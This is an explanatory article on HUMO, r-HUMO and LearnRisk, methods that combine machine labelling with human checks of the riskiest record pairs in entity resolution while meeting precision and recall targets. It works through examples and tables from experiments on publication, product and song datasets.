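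With precision and recall targets of 0.9, the hybrid needed a person to check 7.34 per cent of the publication pairs in DBLP-Scholar and 11.82 per cent of the product pairs in Abt-Buy. At half a minute per pair, that is about 61 hours for DBLP-Scholar and 308 hours for Abt-Buy. The gap is much wider per true match in the pool, at 1.4 checks for DBLP-Scholar and 34 for Abt-Buy. This is partly because matches are rarer in Abt-Buy, and because the names of two different products can be more alike than two shops' names for the same product.

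The sampling search sometimes met its targets less often than guaranteed. With θ at 0.9 and both targets at 0.95, it reached the recall target on DBLP-Scholar in only 76 of 100 runs. If the true success rate were 90%, a set of 100 runs would produce 76 or fewer successes only about four times in 100,000, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

One possible cause is the use of a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, to model the errors in estimated match shares. A share cannot fall below zero, so where shares are tiny, the errors are lopsided and the normal distribution describes them badly. This matters more at high targets because they allow fewer mistakes. On DBLP-Scholar, raising the recall target from 0.9 to 0.95 reduces the number of matches that can be missed from 526 to 263.

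The meaning of θ may also be part of the problem. The Gaussian process calculates its probabilities over all the curves that its covariance function makes plausible, but the experiment used one real pool and changed only which subsets were labelled in each run. A method can be right 90 per cent of the time across many imaginary pools and still be right less often on a particular real one. A company with one pool to label would care about the success rate on that pool.

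### When the match share stops rising

Chen and colleagues also generated artificial pools, because researchers have little control over how badly monotonicity fails in real ones. In the artificial pools, the share of matches rises with similarity along an S-shaped curve, and a parameter σ sets how irregular the curve is. The trend is clear when σ is small, but at σ = 0.5 monotonicity no longer holds, and both the baseline and the hybrid missed the precision target.

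A small change to the five-subset example shows how this can happen. Suppose that the top subset contains 140 matches instead of 198, perhaps because one shop sells many accessories whose names copy the name of the main product. The baseline still checks subsets 2, 3 and 4, finds a share of 0.90 at the top edge and calculates a precision of at least 0.957. The actual precision is 410/470, or 0.872. The checked subsets don't reveal the problem because it lies entirely among pairs that the baseline accepts without checking. The hybrid can make the same mistake because it uses the edge bound whenever that bound is more favourable.

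The baseline does not check D+ directly, though doing so would take little work in this case. If only 70 per cent of the pairs in D+ were matches, a random sample of 59 of them would almost certainly contain an error.

### The cost of higher targets

Hou and colleagues later reran HUMO on the same two pools to compare it with their own system. In their version, the checker labelled whole subsets to fit the curve, up to 5 per cent of all subsets, which is about 25 on DBLP-Scholar and 78 on Abt-Buy. The table gives the number of pairs in the review zone, excluding those already labelled for the curve, and the total share of the pool that the checker inspected.

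| Both targets | DBLP-Scholar: review zone | DBLP-Scholar: all checks | Abt-Buy: review zone | Abt-Buy: all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 463 | 5.4% | 7,894 | 7.5% |
| 0.90 | 1,255 | 6.2% | 13,495 | 9.3% |
| 0.95 | 2,802 | 7.7% | 34,649 | 16.0% |

These totals at 0.9 are somewhat lower than those Chen and colleagues reported for the hybrid, so the exact percentages depend on the implementation. On DBLP-Scholar, about four-fifths of the checks at that target went into estimating the curve. The review zone was so small that a less accurate curve, estimated from fewer labelled subsets, might have required fewer checks overall.

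On Abt-Buy, the review zone accounts for most of the manual checking at high targets. Raising the precision and recall targets from 0.90 to 0.95 added about 21,000 pairs to the zone. The higher recall target requires only 54 more matches, so each one takes roughly 390 extra checks. The zone has to include subsets where nearly every pair is a non-match, and HUMO sends each of those subsets to the checker whole. A person therefore inspects all 200 pairs to find the one or two that the machine got wrong, even if other evidence, such as a shared model number, could be used to rank the pairs within the subset, as r-HUMO does.

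## r-HUMO: people check the pairs most at risk of a wrong label

r-HUMO, short for "risk-aware HUMO", keeps HUMO's subsets and its estimates of their match shares. Within a subset, however, it ranks the pairs by the risk that the machine's label is wrong. A person checks the riskiest pairs and the machine labels the rest. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) tests a simpler design on a working entity-resolution system, where a person reviews every pair whose match probability falls between two thresholds.

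In the five-subset example, suppose the match shares are known exactly and both targets are 0.95. HUMO has a person check all 200 pairs in the middle subset, which contains 80 matches, but the recall target requires finding only 69 of them. A perfect ranking would put the matches first, so the person could stop after 69 checks, while a random order would take about 171. The 69 confirmed matches would also raise precision from 0.945 to 0.953, so nobody would need to check the pairs that the machine accepts.

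### Alternating between the two sides

r-HUMO begins with HUMO's Gaussian process estimate, for which a person labelled between 3 and 5 per cent of the subsets in the experiments. The system then splits the pool where the expected match share crosses one half. Everything below the split goes into D− and everything above it into D+. Apart from the pairs already labelled for the estimate, the review zone is empty. Hou and colleagues fill it in rounds:

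1. If the lower bound on recall is below β, the system takes the subset at the top of D− as its candidate set. A person checks the candidates in order of risk until one of two stopping rules applies.
2. The system adds the next subset down to the candidates and recalculates the risks using the new labels.
3. If the lower bound on precision is below α, the system does the same in D+, starting with its lowest subset and working upwards.
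4. The rounds continue until both bounds meet their targets.

Unchecked candidates keep their machine labels for now but stay in the candidate set, so a person can still check them in a later round.

HUMO's sampling search finds the lower boundary before the upper one. r-HUMO alternates between rejected and accepted pairs because it learns from the labels as they arrive. If a person checked the rejected pairs first, nearly all the labels would come from pairs with low similarity, and risk estimates based on them would be unreliable for the accepted pairs.

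### When to bring in another subset

Both stopping rules use the equivalence proportion (EP), the share of matches in a set of pairs. The system estimates EP for the unchecked candidates by taking the expected number of matches in the whole candidate set, subtracting those the person has found, and dividing by the number of pairs left.

The rules also need to know how well the latest checks have gone. If N is the number of pairs inspected and M the number of matches among them, the marginal equivalence proportion is

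MEP = dM/dN,

where dM and dN are the increases in M and N over a stretch of checking. If the last ten checks found three matches, MEP is 0.3.

On the rejected side, where each match is a machine error, the person stops when either of these holds:

- Next-subset rule: EP(remaining candidates) < EP(next subset down). The person has removed so many matches that the next subset is now a better place to look.
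- Ranking rule: MEP < EP(remaining candidates). The pairs at the top of the ranking contain a smaller share of matches than a random draw from the remaining candidates would, so the ranking no longer beats chance.

Suppose the candidate set has 200 pairs with 20 expected matches, and the next subset has an EP of 0.04. The person checks 20 pairs, then 10, then another 10.

| Pairs checked | Matches found | MEP | Candidates left | Matches expected among them | Their EP |
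|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | 200 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 180 | 10 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 170 | 7 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 160 | 6 | 0.0375 |

The next-subset rule now applies, because 0.0375 is below 0.04. The person has found 14 matches in 40 checks, whereas HUMO would have needed 200 checks to find all 20. If recall is still too low, the system adds the next subset, which makes 360 candidates with about 14 matches, and ranks them all again.

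If the last ten checks had found no matches, the remaining EP would have been 7/160, or 0.044. The next-subset rule would not have applied, but MEP would have been zero and the ranking rule would have stopped the round.

Ten checks are too few to show that a ranking has failed, though. About 4 per cent of the candidates were matches at that point, so even a ranking that did twice as well as chance would find no matches in ten checks about 42 per cent of the time. The definition of MEP doesn't specify the length of the stretch. A longer stretch gives a steadier figure but takes longer to show that the ranking has stopped working.

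Stopping too soon usually does little harm, because the unchecked pairs remain candidates. But the person could end up switching subsets after only a few checks in each, so Hou and colleagues set a minimum number of inspections per round. If a round ends before reaching that minimum, the person checks all the remaining pairs in the candidate subset nearest the original split. r-HUMO then works like HUMO for that subset.

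In D+ the machine's errors are non-matches, so the inequalities reverse. The person stops when the EP of the remaining candidates exceeds the EP of the next subset up, or when MEP exceeds the EP of the remaining candidates. Subset 4 in the earlier example has 180 matches among 200 pairs. If the next subset has an EP of 0.99 and 50 checks find 19 of the 20 non-matches, the remaining 150 pairs include 149 matches. Their EP is 0.993, which is above 0.99, so the person moves on.

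The EP figures come from a fitted curve, so the stopping rules are only as reliable as the fit. If the curve had predicted 12 matches in the first example instead of 20, the person would have found more matches than predicted, leaving an expected minus two. The next-subset rule would then have applied well before the fortieth check.

### Requesting several pairs at once

In its basic form, r-HUMO requests one label, waits for it, and updates EP and MEP before selecting another pair. This is awkward if the checkers are busy or work at different times, so Hou and colleagues calculate how many labels must come in before either rule could apply and request that many at once.

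Let n be the number of remaining candidates, E their EP, and E_next the EP of the next subset down. If the ranking works, MEP falls as checking proceeds, so the next x checks should find at most MEP·x matches. The EP of the candidates left after those checks is then at least

(E·n − MEP·x) / (n − x).

Setting this equal to E_next and solving for x gives the earliest point at which the next-subset rule could apply:

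N₁ = n·(E − E_next) / (MEP − E_next)

For the ranking rule, the earliest stop would come if every new check found a non-match. Suppose that the current MEP is m′/n′, meaning m′ matches in the last n′ checks. After x more checks without a match, MEP would be m′/(n′ + x), while the EP of the remaining candidates would have risen to E·n/(n − x). The two are equal at

N₂ = (m′·n − E·n′·n) / (m′ + E·n)

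After the first 20 checks in the worked example, n is 180, E·n is 10, m′ is 10 and n′ is 20. Then

N₁ = 180 × (0.0556 − 0.04) / (0.50 − 0.04) ≈ 6.1

N₂ = (1,800 − 200) / 20 = 80

The system uses the smaller figure to set the batch size. The next-subset rule could first apply after the seventh label, so the system can request seven pairs at once. This assumes that the match rate does not rise. If the next three pairs were all matches, the rule would already apply after three labels, and the other four checks might have been more useful elsewhere.

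In the experiments, batches barely changed the total number of checks. With both targets at 0.95 on Abt-Buy, the review zone had 34,557 pairs in batch mode and 34,547 in one-at-a-time mode. Batches cut exchanges between person and machine by about 90 per cent on DBLP-Scholar at every target. On Abt-Buy, they cut exchanges by 83 per cent at targets of 0.80 but only 45 per cent at 0.95. One likely reason is that higher targets push the search into subsets with very few matches, where neighbouring EPs are almost equal and N₁ is small.

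### Learning from individual words

The pairs in a candidate set have nearly the same similarity, so a risk score needs evidence beyond similarity. Hou and colleagues use the words themselves, because the similarity score depends on how many words two records share but not on which ones. For each word t, r-HUMO gives a pair the feature Same(t) if t appears in both records, or Diff(t) if it appears in only one.

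Pairing Buy's EZXS88W switch with Abt's page for the same switch gives the feature Same(EZXS88W). Pairing that Abt page with Buy's EZXS55W switch gives Diff(EZXS55W) and Diff(EZXS88W) instead. Both pairs have Same(Linksys), which is little help in deciding whether either pair matches.

From the pairs a person has already checked, the system calculates a match rate and a variance for each feature f:

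E(f) = matches among the checked pairs with f / number of checked pairs with f

V(f) = sum of (L − E(f))² / (number of checked pairs with f − 1)

L is 1 for a pair the person labelled a match and 0 for one they labelled a non-match, and the sum runs over the checked pairs with f.

A shared model number is strong evidence to a human reader, but r-HUMO may be unable to use it. Same(EZXS88W) has no match rate until a person has checked a pair that shares the word EZXS88W. If only one pair in the pool shares it, that check already labels the pair, and there are no others for the match rate to help label. The method learns more from words that recur across many pairs. For instance, if "refurbished" appears in only one name of a pair, that may often indicate two different listings.

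To combine the features, Hou and colleagues borrow from portfolio theory, the branch of finance that calculates the risk of a collection of investments. Each feature corresponds to a stock, and a pair to a portfolio of stocks. If the features are independent, a pair d has

mean E(d) = sum of w·E(f)

variance V(d) = sum of w²·V(f)

where the weights w of its features add up to one. In the simplest version all the weights are equal. r-HUMO instead uses information value, a statistic that is larger for features that separate matches from non-matches well.

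Suppose a rejected pair has three equally weighted features, with match rates of 0.18, 0.05 and 0.01 among many checked pairs, giving it a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. Another rejected pair has 36 features, each with a match rate of 0.10, giving it a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

### Ranking by the worst tenth

r-HUMO ranks the pairs by conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that investors use for the average loss in the worst cases. For a rejected pair, the loss is the probability that the pair is a match after all. With θ at 0.9, the CVaR is the average of that probability over the worst tenth of its distribution. The distribution is Gaussian, so the calculation is short:

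risk of a rejected pair = mean + 1.755 × standard deviation

risk of an accepted pair = 1 − mean + 1.755 × standard deviation

The figure 1.755 is the average of the top tenth of a standard normal distribution. By this formula, the pair with three features has a risk of 0.343 and the pair with 36 features a risk of 0.188. The person checks the pair with three features first, although its mean is lower.

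This may not be the right order. By r-HUMO's estimates, the pair with three features has an 8 per cent chance of being a match, and the other has a 10 per cent chance. If these means are right and the aim is to find as many errors as possible in the next check, the person should start with the higher mean. The case for adding the standard deviation is that the means are rough. A pair with little evidence behind its estimate may be much riskier than it looks, and checking it also improves the estimates for other pairs with the same words.

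That defence is weaker because V(f) measures how much a feature's labels differ from one another, rather than how little is known about the feature. V(f) doesn't approach zero as labels accumulate. For a feature that matches half the time, it is 0.278 after ten labels and 0.250 after a thousand. The standard error of the match rate, which does measure uncertainty, falls from about 0.16 to 0.016 over the same labels.

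The formula can badly underestimate uncertainty when there are few labels. If a person has checked two pairs with a certain feature and neither was a match, the formula gives that feature a match rate and variance of zero. A feature with one match in a hundred checked pairs has a standard deviation of 0.10. r-HUMO therefore assigns more uncertainty to the feature with a hundred labels than to the one with two.

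A pair's variance also depends heavily on how many words its records contain. The two example pairs differ so much only because of this, since their individual features have similar variances. Thirty-six independent pieces of evidence would justify a narrower margin than three, but the words in a product description tend to occur in groups, so they are not independent. Hou and colleagues also built a version that allows for this dependence and found that it improved the results only marginally.

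Averaging also dilutes decisive evidence. Suppose one feature has a match rate of 1 and four others have rates of 0.05. With equal weights, the pair's mean is 0.24, and ten more features with rates of 0.05 would reduce it to 0.11. With Fellegi and Sunter's match weights, by contrast, a field that almost never agrees by coincidence can outweigh several uninformative ones. Information-value weights reduce the dilution but don't remove it.

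Finally, the Gaussian curve extends below 0 and above 1, as it does in HUMO's estimates. For the pair with mean 0.08 and standard deviation 0.15, about 30 per cent of the curve lies below zero. A rejected pair with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.4 would have a risk of 1.20. If the curves are cut off at 0 and 1 and rescaled, the risks of the two example pairs become 0.367 and 0.188. Their order stays the same, but the order of other pairs could change.

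All these faults affect the order in which people check pairs. The bounds on precision and recall come from the Gaussian process and the confirmed matches, so a poor ranking should lead to more checks rather than directly to worse labels.

### Spending a fixed budget

*Improving Machine-based Entity Resolution with Limited Human Effort* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2018) covers the case where users have a fixed amount of human time and no particular target. A classifier labels every pair, and a person may check k of them, chosen to include as many machine errors as possible. As in r-HUMO, the person checks the riskiest pairs and the system then recalculates the risks, repeating until the budget runs out.

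This version does not guarantee any level of precision or recall. Correcting 300 errors doesn't show how many are left, and the checked pairs are not a random sample from which to estimate the number.

The risk model starts from the classifier's own match probability, which serves as a prior, or initial estimate. Checked pairs then supply observations. A checked pair with exactly the same word features as the target would be ideal, but such pairs are scarce, so the model also uses partial overlaps. Suppose that the target has three features and that a checked non-match has two of them. The third feature has a match rate of 0.3 among other checked pairs. With equal weights, the observation is

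(0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.15

If the checked pair had been a match, the observation would have been (1 + 0.3)/2, or 0.65. A checked pair's label counts less when the pair lacks more of the target's features. The model leaves out any feature that no checked pair has.

A Bayesian update combines the prior with the average observation. In most such updates, the prior matters less as data accumulate. Here the formula sets the prior's strength in proportion to the number of observations, so that its share remains constant:

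new mean = θ × classifier's probability + (1 − θ) × average observation

If θ is 0.8, a classifier's probability of 0.30 and an average observation of 0.80 give a new mean of 0.40, whether there are ten observations or ten thousand. So when a classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of product, its probability still largely determines the new mean, however many corrections a person makes.

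Chen and colleagues use θ both for this confidence in the classifier and for the tail of the CVaR. They set it to 0.8, so the score averages over the worst fifth of the distribution instead of the worst tenth. They also truncate the Gaussian at 0 and 1, which r-HUMO's published formulas don't do.

The tests used a support vector machine trained on 1 per cent of the DBLP-Scholar pairs and 2 per cent of the Abt-Buy pairs. It did well on publications (precision 0.917, recall 0.875) and badly on products (precision 0.567, recall 0.338). For the same number of checks, the risk model found more errors than ranking pairs by the classifier's probability alone or sending a person the pairs about which the classifier was least certain. Its lead grew at first, then shrank as fewer errors remained.

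These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of CVaR. The risk model had the word features and the person's latest labels, which the other rankings lacked, so it might have done just as well by ranking pairs by their updated mean. The experiment supports correcting errors directly once further training stops helping. After the first few rounds, checking risky pairs gave a higher F1 than active learning, which used the same number of labels to retrain the classifier.

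### LearnRisk: rules in place of words

The two risk models described so far calculate their scores from fixed formulas. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable and Learnable Risk Analysis for Entity Resolution*, introduced LearnRisk, which adjusts the score to fit labelled examples of the classifier's errors. It also replaces the individual words with rules that apply to many pairs.

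A LearnRisk rule is one-sided. For example, one rule is that two publication records with different years are probably not the same paper. If the years agree, the rule implies nothing, since thousands of papers come out every year. Such a rule is good for catching errors, though poor for labelling pairs. If the classifier has matched two records with different years, the label is suspect because of that difference.

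Many of the rules depend on measures of difference. Chen and colleagues give the example of two papers, one by Brinkhoff, Kriegel, Schneider and Seeger, and the other by the same people without Schneider. The lists share three of four names, a similarity of 0.75, which suggests a match. A measure that counts the names found in only one list gives one, which suggests the papers are different. Another measure counts distinctive words that appear in only one record. A rule based on it could flag the EZXS55W and EZXS88W switches even if nobody had ever checked a pair containing either number, which r-HUMO's features can't do.

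LearnRisk finds its rules with decision trees, which split a set of labelled pairs again and again by simple conditions. The usual way to judge a split is the Gini index, which measures how mixed the resulting groups are. For a group with a share t of matches, the Gini value is

G = 1 − t² − (1 − t)²

It is zero if all the labels agree and 0.5 if they divide evenly. An ordinary tree averages this value over both groups, weighted by size. LearnRisk scores each group separately and keeps the better score:

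one-sided score = smaller of λ/|group| + (1 − λ)·G(group) over the two groups

The term with λ penalises very small groups, and Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.2. Suppose a condition picks out 300 non-matches from 1,000 pairs that include 100 matches. The other 700 pairs still contain both matches and non-matches, so the ordinary index improves only from 0.18 to 0.17. But the one-sided score is 0.0007, close to the best possible, so LearnRisk keeps the condition. Trees have at most four levels, so a person can read the rules.

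LearnRisk then uses rules the way r-HUMO used words. Each rule has a match rate, taken from the classifier's training data, and a pair's mean and variance again come from weighted sums. The classifier's probability is one more feature, with more weight when close to 0 or 1. But LearnRisk learns the weights and variances, which r-HUMO calculated. A rule's variance no longer has to equal the spread of its labels, so training can correct that fault if doing so improves the ranking.

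LearnRisk also replaces CVaR with value at risk (VaR). At a level of 0.9, VaR is the point where the worst tenth of the distribution begins, and CVaR is the average beyond that point. For an untruncated Gaussian, a rejected pair's VaR is its mean plus 1.282 standard deviations, so the two pairs from the r-HUMO example would score 0.272 and 0.164, in the same order as before. LearnRisk truncates the Gaussian at 0 and 1, as the fixed-budget model does.

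Training compares the pairs two at a time. If pair i has risk γᵢ and pair j has risk γⱼ, the model's probability that i should rank above j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(γⱼ − γᵢ))

Suppose the classifier mislabelled i but labelled j correctly. The training penalty is −ln p. With risks of 0.4 for i and 0.6 for j, the order is wrong and the penalty is 0.80. Swapping the risks reduces it to 0.60. Gradient descent reduces the total penalty by repeatedly making small changes to the weights and variances.

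### How well the learned ranking finds errors

Chen and colleagues measured the rankings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled pair ranks above a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The classifier was DeepMatcher, a neural network for entity resolution. In the first three tests below, it trained on 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the pairs in a collection of song records. In the other two, it trained on one pair of sources and labelled another.

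| Test | Fixed-budget model of 2018 | LearnRisk |
|---|---|---|
| Songs, 10% for training | 0.798 | 0.989 |
| Songs, 20% for training | 0.830 | 0.984 |
| Songs, 30% for training | 0.936 | 0.992 |
| Trained on DBLP-ACM, used on DBLP-Scholar | 0.720 | 0.991 |
| Trained on Abt-Buy, used on Amazon-Google | 0.872 | 0.939 |

LearnRisk does better every time, and its scores vary much less. In the last two tests, it had the advantage of training labels from the new sources. LearnRisk needs such labels in addition to the checks, whereas r-HUMO learns only from checks that also count towards the finished labelling. But it may not need many. On DBLP-Scholar and Abt-Buy, LearnRisk still beat all the alternatives when its risk training used a random 1 per cent of the pairs, or roughly 400 to 500 labels. It also needs the classifier's training data to build its rules.

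Even with an AUROC of 0.99, a person may have to check many correct labels when errors are rare. If a classifier mislabels 100 of 50,000 pairs, a ranking with that AUROC places about 500 correct pairs, on average, above each mislabelled one. A person working down the list could inspect several correct labels for every wrong one. Chen and colleagues note that risk analysis can reduce human work in a system like r-HUMO, but their experiments don't test LearnRisk in one, so they don't show how many checks it would save at a given precision and recall.

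### Using the risk score to retrain the classifier

The same group later used LearnRisk without a person checking the risky pairs. In *Adaptive Deep Learning for Entity Resolution by Risk Analysis*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) retrain the classifier on the unlabelled pool to reduce the estimated risk of its labels. For each pair, LearnRisk calculates the risk of calling it a match and the risk of calling it a non-match, and retraining pushes the classifier towards the label with the lower risk.

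One test applied a classifier trained on DBLP-ACM to DBLP-Scholar, where its F1 was about 0.20. Of the 1,000 pairs LearnRisk ranked as riskiest, 877 were errors, and retraining raised F1 to 0.92. Errors were common in this test, since an F1 that low implies the classifier had mislabelled at least one pair in six. Chen and colleagues found smaller gains where the original classifier was already good, and they note that risk analysis is harder there.

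Retraining can also make correct labels wrong. In the first round of another test, on DBLP-ACM, it corrected 270 of the classifier's 289 errors but reversed 39 correct labels, leaving 58 errors. A reliable person checking the same pairs would have introduced no new errors. Retraining takes no human time beyond the labelling for the risk model, but it gives no bound on the number of errors that remain.

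A more recent version, MultiRisk, handles classification into more than two categories. *Adaptive Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Subtype Prediction Via Misprediction Risk Analysis* (Gul, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to images of breast tissue in seven categories, from normal to invasive cancer. Its rules use an image's distance from the typical image of each category and the categories of the images nearest to it. On the original images, MultiRisk reached an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.746 for LearnRisk and 0.73 for the classifier's own confidence.

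These scores are far below those for publications and songs. An image has no publication year or model number that could contradict the classifier, and the rules come from neural networks much like the one they are meant to check. MultiRisk's features are also strongly correlated, so it replaces LearnRisk's fixed feature weights with weights that vary by image. When Gul and colleagues tested this replacement separately, it changed the AUROC of the risk ranking by at most a tenth of a percentage point on two of their three datasets.

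## What the r-HUMO experiments show, and how firm its guarantee is

Hou and colleagues tested r-HUMO on DBLP-Scholar, Abt-Buy and a third pool, Songs. Songs comes from a table of a million song records, some of them duplicates. After filtering, it has 289,893 pairs, of which 13,756, or one in 21, are true matches. Of the three pools, it also departs furthest from monotonicity, which fails there for similarities between 0.70 and 0.82.

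The experiments used equal precision and recall targets, at seven levels from 0.80 to 0.95, with θ set to 0.9. Each result is an average over 20 runs, because the subsets labelled to fit the curve vary from run to run. A program with the true labels replaced the human checker, so the experiments leave out human error. DBLP-Scholar has no result at 0.80 because the machine's first labels already exceeded that level.

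### Savings in the review zone and overall

With both targets at 0.90 on DBLP-Scholar, the review zone shrank from 1,255 pairs under HUMO to 538 under r-HUMO, a cut of 57 per cent. These counts exclude the pairs that a person also had to label to fit the curve. Both systems needed the same number of these, just under 5 per cent of each pool, or about 4,930 pairs on DBLP-Scholar, 15,460 on Abt-Buy and 14,380 on Songs.

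| Pool | Both targets | Review zone: HUMO | Review zone: r-HUMO | Cut | All checks: HUMO | All checks: r-HUMO | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-Scholar | 0.85 | 463 | 151 | 67% | 5,397 | 5,085 | 6% |
| DBLP-Scholar | 0.90 | 1,255 | 538 | 57% | 6,189 | 5,472 | 12% |
| DBLP-Scholar | 0.95 | 2,802 | 1,786 | 36% | 7,736 | 6,720 | 13% |
| Abt-Buy | 0.85 | 7,894 | 7,179 | 9% | 23,358 | 22,643 | 3% |
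| Abt-Buy | 0.90 | 13,495 | 10,662 | 21% | 28,959 | 26,126 | 10% |
| Abt-Buy | 0.95 | 34,649 | 34,136 | 1% | 50,113 | 49,600 | 1% |
| Songs | 0.85 | 68,598 | 43,055 | 37% | 82,977 | 57,434 | 31% |
| Songs | 0.90 | 75,698 | 74,156 | 2% | 90,077 | 88,535 | 2% |
| Songs | 0.95 | 89,742 | 88,190 | 2% | 104,121 | 102,569 | 1% |

r-HUMO's average was lower in every setting, but the total saving exceeds 15 per cent only on Songs with targets of 0.85 or less. At 0.80 on that pool, it reaches 45 per cent, or about 290 hours at half a minute per pair. At 0.90 on DBLP-Scholar, it is about six hours.

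Some of the smallest savings may be noise. Hou and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied, but their comparison with batch mode gives a second set of averages for r-HUMO. On Abt-Buy at 0.925, the review zone averages 27,380 pairs in one set and 25,615 in the other. That difference is about twice the 893 pairs r-HUMO saved over HUMO in the same setting. The comparison with HUMO could still be fair if both systems used the same fitted curve in each run, but a saving of 1 or 2 per cent is hard to trust without the results of each run.

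### Loose estimates cost more than a poor ranking

In another experiment, Hou and colleagues gave both systems the exact number of matches in every subset. No real user would have these counts, but the results help separate the extra work caused by an imperfect ranking of the pairs from that caused by an imprecise estimate of how many matches remain.

The table below compares the review zones at precision and recall targets of 0.90. Its first column gives the calculated number of checks a perfect ranking would need. The machine's initial labels already had a precision above 0.90 on all three pools, so only recall had to rise. It started at 0.84 on DBLP-Scholar, 0.66 on Abt-Buy and 0.34 on Songs.

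| Pool | Perfect ranking, exact counts | r-HUMO, exact counts | r-HUMO, estimated counts | HUMO, estimated counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-Scholar | about 310 | 373 | 538 | 1,255 |
| Abt-Buy | about 260 | 4,045 | 10,662 | 13,495 |
| Songs | about 7,700 | 19,584 | 74,156 | 75,698 |

The ranking is close to perfect on DBLP-Scholar. It could be much better on the other two pools, but imprecise estimates add even more checks there than the ranking's flaws do. Exact counts help HUMO little, reducing its review zone on Abt-Buy from 13,495 pairs to 12,671. With them, r-HUMO therefore needs 68 per cent fewer checks than HUMO on that pool, up from 21 per cent.

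r-HUMO requires extra checks when its bound on recall is too conservative, because a person has to keep looking for matches after recall has passed the target. On Abt-Buy, with a target of 0.90, it took about 6,600 extra checks to find about 12 more matches than necessary, or about 550 checks per match. On Songs, recall reached 0.966, and 54,600 extra checks found about 900 unnecessary matches.

Abt-Buy at 0.95 is an exception. Even with exact counts, r-HUMO needed 32,020 checks, only 4 per cent fewer than HUMO. Better estimates would hardly help, because the word features don't distinguish the last few matches from the non-matches around them.

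### A random baseline that does worse than chance

Hou and colleagues also compared the risk ranking with two simpler ways to choose the same number of pairs to check, one picking them at random and the other ordering them by distance from the centre of the similarity scale. With 34,136 checks on Abt-Buy, r-HUMO reached a recall of 0.951, while both alternatives stayed at 0.659.

Neither baseline is strong. Random checks find few errors when most labels are right, and the machine's mistakes may not lie near the centre of the similarity scale. On Abt-Buy, for example, many matches have low similarities. A better baseline would start at the boundary between accepted and rejected pairs and work outwards, roughly as HUMO does.

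The random results are also too poor to come from a random draw over the whole pool. On Songs, the largest budget was 88,190 checks, or 32 per cent of the pairs not already labelled. A random draw of that size should find about 32 per cent of the missed matches and raise recall from 0.34 to about 0.55, but the published figure is 0.345. On Abt-Buy, the same calculation gives about 0.70, and the published figure is 0.659. Perhaps the program drew from only part of the pool, or there is an error in the results. The comparison with HUMO is therefore better evidence for the risk ranking than the comparison with random selection.

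### Active learning with a precision target

Another alternative is the active-learning method of Arasu and colleagues, in which people label pairs only to train a classifier. The method searches for the classifier with the highest recall among those that meet a precision target, but sets no target for recall. The classifier labels the pool by itself, so no one corrects its errors.

Their method searches through the classifier's possible settings, which can take a great many labels if there are several similarity measures. Bellare and colleagues reduce the number by attaching a price to low precision. With a target of 0.9, a classifier may declare one false match for every nine true ones. Its slack is therefore

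slack = true positives / 9 − false positives,

which is negative if precision is too low. For a target τ, the multiplier on the true positives is (1 − τ)/τ. The paper prints this fraction upside down, which at 0.9 would allow nine false matches for every true one.

In simplified form, the method chooses a price λ and trains the classifier that maximises

true positives + λ × slack.

Suppose classifier A finds 800 true matches and declares 60 false ones, while B finds 900 and declares 150. A meets the target with a slack of 28.9, while B misses it with a slack of −50. B has the higher total when λ is zero, but A does once λ exceeds 1.27. A binary search finds the smallest λ at which the classifier with the highest total meets the target. For a pool the size of DBLP-Scholar, this takes at most about 33 rounds.

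The search can miss the best classifier. If C finds 820 true matches and declares 80 false ones, it meets the target and has higher recall than A. But for every penalty weight, either A or B scores better than C, so the search never selects C.

In tests on four sets of records, the price method usually needed around 500 labels, sometimes over 3,000 fewer than the earlier method. Both methods checked precision on samples of 100 pairs, which is a loose test. If passing requires 90 correct out of 100, a classifier with a true precision of 0.85 will still pass about one time in ten.

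Hou and colleagues tried both methods, found that they performed similarly, and published the results for the earlier one. The results below compare that method with r-HUMO with the targets at 0.90.

| Pool | Active learning: recall | Active learning: checks | r-HUMO: recall | r-HUMO: checks | Extra checks per extra match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-Scholar | 0.766 | 3,170 | 0.915 | 5,472 | 3 |
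| Abt-Buy | 0.115 | 910 | 0.911 | 26,126 | 29 |
| Songs | 0.311 | 1,570 | 0.966 | 88,535 | 10 |

On DBLP-Scholar, r-HUMO is clearly worth the extra work if missing a match matters at all. On Abt-Buy, active learning found only one match in nine, but it needed less than 4% of the checks that r-HUMO did. That recall is too low for a user who needs 0.9, but it might be enough for someone who wants a few reliable matches.

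Active learning also missed its precision target on DBLP-Scholar at all six target levels. For the 0.90 target, the recall and F1 that Hou and colleagues report imply a precision of about 0.88.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to active learning, because its classifiers had only two similarity measures on each of DBLP-Scholar and Abt-Buy. Active learning also couldn't use more checks to find the matches it missed. But it gives the user a classifier that can label new records, whereas r-HUMO's guarantee covers a single pool.

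### What the guarantee depends on

r-HUMO's bounds hold if the Gaussian process describes the match shares correctly. Hou and colleagues don't prove that the whole procedure meets its targets with probability θ. The system recalculates its bounds as labels arrive and stops the first time both pass, which raises the problem of repeated testing.

The danger is smaller than it looks, because most of the recalculations don't involve a new estimate. Let U be the initial upper bound on the number of matches among the rejected pairs, and L the initial lower bound on the number among the accepted ones. When a person finds r matches among the rejected pairs, the system subtracts r from the estimated number remaining and leaves the margin of error unchanged. Ignoring the pairs labelled to fit the curve, the recall bound is

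recall ≥ (L + r) / (L + U).

L and U stay fixed, so the system only checks whether r has reached a fixed number. If L is 700, U is 350 and the recall target is 0.90, that number is 245. If the two initial bounds are right, recall is at least 0.90 when the person finds the 245th match, however many times the system has repeated the calculation. The same argument works for precision.

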